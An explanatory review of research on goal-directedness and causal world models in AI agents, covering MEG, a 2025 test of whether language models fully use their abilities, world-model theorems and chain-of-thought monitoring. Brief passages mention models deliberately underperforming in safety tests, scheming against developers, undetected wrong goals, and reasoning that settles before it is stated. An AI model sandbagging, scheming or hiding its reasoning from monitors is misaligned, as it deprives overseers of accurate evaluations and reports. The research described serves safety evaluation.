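The behavioural test works only if the observer's causal model matches the agent's. Ward and colleagues argue that a capable agent's model will be roughly right, citing a theorem by Richens and Everitt. The theorem concerns an agent that must choose a good policy when told about a change in its environment, without further training. If the agent can do this for a large enough range of changes, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment.

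The changes are interventions that alter one or more variables without reference to the others, and random mixtures of such interventions. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that in turn affects the utility. A system that classifies medical images meets this last condition, but a robot that moves objects around does not. Environments whose probabilities and utilities happen to cancel out exactly are exceptions to the theorem.

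The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. In the earlier lawn example, the sprinkler runs on 10% of rainy days and 60% of dry ones. Suppose an agent wins 1 point for guessing correctly whether the sprinkler is on. An observer knows the scoring but not the percentages, and sees only the guesses.

The observer makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise switches the sprinkler on directly. The agent knows *q*, but not which of the two has happened. If *s* is the unknown chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain, the agent is indifferent when

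*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) = 0.5

An optimal agent switches from "on" to "off" as *q* rises past 0.556, which gives *s* = 0.1. A similar experiment for dry weather, with the sprinkler switched off instead of on, gives 0.6. Since the two results differ, rain must affect the sprinkler. If the observer leaves the weather alone, the same method gives the sprinkler's overall rate, 45%, so it must rain on 30% of days. The observer can thus recover the whole model from the agent's guesses, even though the agent never mentioned rain.

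Real agents make mistakes, and an agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the guesser's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, and the observer's estimate of *s* could range from about 5% to 14%. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows at most in proportion to it. The observer may also miss weak causal links. They also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

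The theorem does not show how an agent stores its model. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one can be worked out from the other. A table listing the right policy for every intervention would also qualify, even though it contains no explicit causal diagram. The theorem also does not show that ordinary training produces such an agent, since the training data may not contain enough information to learn the causes.

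The condition on decisions also excludes most agents that act on the world over time, though Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title includes the claim that agents learn causal models "even under mediation", the case the 2024 theorem leaves out.

### Measuring goal-directedness

On December 14, 2024, Everitt introduced a further paper on Bluesky by asking whether one can measure how agentic a system is. The 2022 definition allowed only a yes or no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

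To calculate MEG for a given goal, one first needs to know what an imperfect agent with that goal would do. The paper assumes that, at any level of success, the agent's behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this means

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. One then chooses the β that best predicts the system's real behaviour, and compares the prediction with a random guess:

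MEG = average of log P(action) − log(1 / number of actions)

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly this 80%. With natural logarithms, the calculation is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same prediction. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Larger problems allow higher scores, because they offer more chances to see evidence of a goal.

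When an agent's goal is unknown, researchers can calculate MEG for every goal in a set and take the highest score. The choice of set matters a great deal, as MacDermott and colleagues found in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge, the score for the official goal fell, because more policies could reach it by luck, but the highest score over a wider set of goals stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official one.

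If the set is too broad, the measure becomes useless, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly that. For this reason, according to the paper, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. If the set leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

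The score also covers only situations the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. Everitt's question on Bluesky was about how agentic a system is, but MEG measures this only for a particular environment and set of possible goals.

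## Language models and general agents, from 2025

A system can get a low MEG score because it lacks the ability to reach a goal or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its abilities towards its given goal. By this definition, a model that is bad at measuring can build a poor tower of blocks and still be fully goal-directed, as long as it fully uses the abilities it has.

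### Ability and effort

The score compares a model's actual performance with random choices and with what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

```
                   actual performance − random performance
goal-directedness = ------------------------------------------
                   full-ability performance − random performance
```

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

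The tests take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements have random errors of around 10%, so it needs several to get a good estimate.

To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers first ask it to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, a program adds errors of the same size to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring ability would let it average 17.4 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4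 − 15) = 0.75.

In one of the three other main tasks, the model is given the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out "thinking" models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results cover only ordinary chat models.

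Most of these models didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could carry out a building plan almost perfectly when the instructions included the plan, but they did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

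Everitt opened his thread about the paper by asking whether language models try as hard as they could. The paper found that most of the eight models do not. The result is less clear for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored so close to 1 that the shortfall could be due to chance. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the test, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It describes the test as mostly saturated, since there is little room left to show whether later models are more goal-directed. According to the post, this kind of goal-directedness is unlikely to have much to do with scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, but the test might help catch models that deliberately underperform in safety tests.

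The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the information-gathering task, and its towers improved. When they told it that its answer didn't matter, its towers got worse. Both effects were larger with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below the level that its measuring ability should have allowed. This is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score, unless the gap with five blocks was larger than the average gap over three, four and five.

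A model may score low because it is pursuing another goal, rather than because it lacks effort. For example, it may take few measurements because its developers trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly. The method also assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, and it works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts. In three of the four main tasks, some models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

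### Measurements inside the model

More recent work combines tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text. Their project's post, *Introducing Project Telos*, names the 2025 test as one of its inspirations.

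The model did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Some wrong turns may therefore come from inaccuracies in the map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, which the moves alone could not have shown.

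The opposite can also happen. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by the same model. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it took itself to be, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value the model gave up with each move, by its own standards. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and walked into it anyway.

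The estimated values are a weak point in this calculation because they predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning and 29% before it. Random guessing among four directions would get 25%.

### The observer's part

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Most of their objections concern MEG. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three goals. The MEG score therefore depends on which goals the observer thinks of testing. Adding a second mouse makes the measurement harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

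Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect to find goals inside a system either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

That experiment provides little evidence about language models, because its networks only classified data points and the probe took their raw weights as input. Arghal and colleagues, by contrast, read a model's activity while it was working and could recover the approximate location of its goal.

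The objection about the cheese is stronger. MacDermott and colleagues ran into the same problem in their grid experiment. They could accept much of the criticism, since they attribute goals only where this helps prediction. The 2025 test avoids part of the problem by stating the goal in the prompt, but it can't detect what else a model has learned to pursue.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the 2025 test could in theory handle some cases that cause trouble for MEG, because it accounts for what a system can do. They also accept such measures as practical tools if researchers are open about the assumptions. They themselves propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

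### What a general agent must know

An agent's choices can also reveal what it has learned about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which Everitt co-wrote, proves that this is true of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps. An observer can use such an agent's policy to reconstruct a model that predicts what each action will do.

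The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. A goal is a series of subgoals or a choice between several such series. One series might be cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest series. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

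In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot has learned that a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to find out this number. The robot must turn left or right, then push the door ten times. It succeeds after a left turn if the door opens at most *r* times, and after a right turn if the door opens more than *r* times.

When *r* is 2, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, so the robot turns right. When *r* is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it turns left. The observer can work out from this switch that the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The observer can reconstruct the rules of the whole environment by repeating this for every action in every state.

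An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If *p* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When *p* = 0.3 and the depth is 101, an agent with at least 90% of the best possible success rate gives an estimate within 0.07 of *p*. An agent with only half the best possible success rate gives one within 0.09. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the first agent's error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and still have a poor model of rare events, including disasters.

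The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the result of its next action, even optimal choices put no limits on the probabilities. To choose between two doors, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to open, not how likely either is.

The researchers tried a version of the method on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The environment was tiny, and it isn't yet known whether the method can work for an agent in the real world.

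The 2024 theorem was about agents that adapt when their environment changes, while this one is about agents that can take on new goals in the same environment. Unlike the earlier theorem, it covers agents whose actions change the world, but the model it recovers contains less causal information. For example, if two things always change together, an agent may only need to predict both to achieve its goals. If someone interferes with one of them, the agent needs to know which causes the other.

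On Bluesky, Everitt summed up the result by saying that agents "are" world models. The paper's title uses "contain", while ML Anthology's list of Jonathan Richens's publications gives the title as "General Agents Need World Models". The theorem proves that an observer could work out the environment's rules from the agent's policy, and "contain" is the closest of the three words to that. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. They also say there is no "model-free path" to general agents. But developers might still produce such an agent with training methods that never build an explicit model, as long as it learns the same information in some other form.

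*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the theorem's assumptions by extending it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. The theorem covers the random agents only if they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. Otherwise the robot could meet the requirement by tossing a coin to choose left or right, without knowing anything about the door.

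Cifuentes's proof also works with simpler goals, each combining only two sequences of results. In the original proof, the goal of at most three openings in ten pushes covers 176 sequences.

### What an observer cannot infer

These theorems suppose that an observer can set the agent many goals or see how it responds to many changes. Someone who can only watch an agent pursue one goal in one environment learns much less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what such an observer can conclude about the agent's choices in other environments. They assume that the agent maximizes its expected utility and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

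In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. One model of the disease fits all the training data and implies that A would help 20% of these patients and B 80%. Another fits the data equally well and implies 80% for A and 40% for B. Patients with naturally good blood pressure may differ in other ways from those who have it because of a drug, and the training data don't show how much this matters. An observer therefore can't tell which model the AI has learned or which treatment it will choose.

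Without data on the AI's past behaviour, the advantage that it sees in B could be anything from −1 to +1. In this example, the data narrow that range to between −0.4 and +0.8. To be sure that the AI won't choose A, an observer would need the lower limit to be above zero. That is more likely if good blood pressure was common in training, or if the observer has watched the AI in several environments.

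If the AI knows that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how, an observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out either treatment. An observer also can't tell whether the AI believes it is being fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with that belief, and also with the belief that the difference would have been large. Beliefs about harm are easier to infer, because behaviour puts upper and lower limits on how much harm the AI expects from a decision.

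These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. If its real goal is only similar to the one in the training data, the limits are wider, and if the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, there are no limits. Safety researchers often worry about this situation, in which an AI has learned the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Arghal and colleagues cite these results as one reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

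### Wider views and the work in 2026

In June 2025 Everitt wrote on Bluesky in support of non-agentic AI, meaning systems that make predictions or answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. The April 2025 paper on language models had already suggested that developers could design them to be less agentic. But the difference between the two kinds of system may be small. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective, so someone could turn a good predictor into an agent by adding a goal and a planner. Everitt regards agency as a matter of degree.

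Everitt has also expressed doubts about a trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, reported by METR, an independent evaluator of AI. The April 2025 test suggests that a model may fail at a long task even though it can do each part, which complicates any such measure. Everitt may or may not have had this in mind.

Another theme of his posts is the value of honest chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In a related summary for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue that a model needs this written reasoning to reach its answer on hard tasks, so people who monitor it can expect to find relevant information there.

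The maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues only partly support this. When they gave the model reasoning taken from a different decision, its choice followed that reasoning, so the text affects what the model does. But the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the text clearly stated the decision, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

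Shah and Farquhar describe the causal work as an attempt to learn how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. In that part of the summary, they name only one paper, the June 2025 theorem, and mention continuing work on measuring goal-directedness in language models. The safety team as a whole now concentrates more on getting its methods into Google's products. In the causal work, the team still hopes to develop a general theory of "behavioural interpretability" and practical tools for AI agents.
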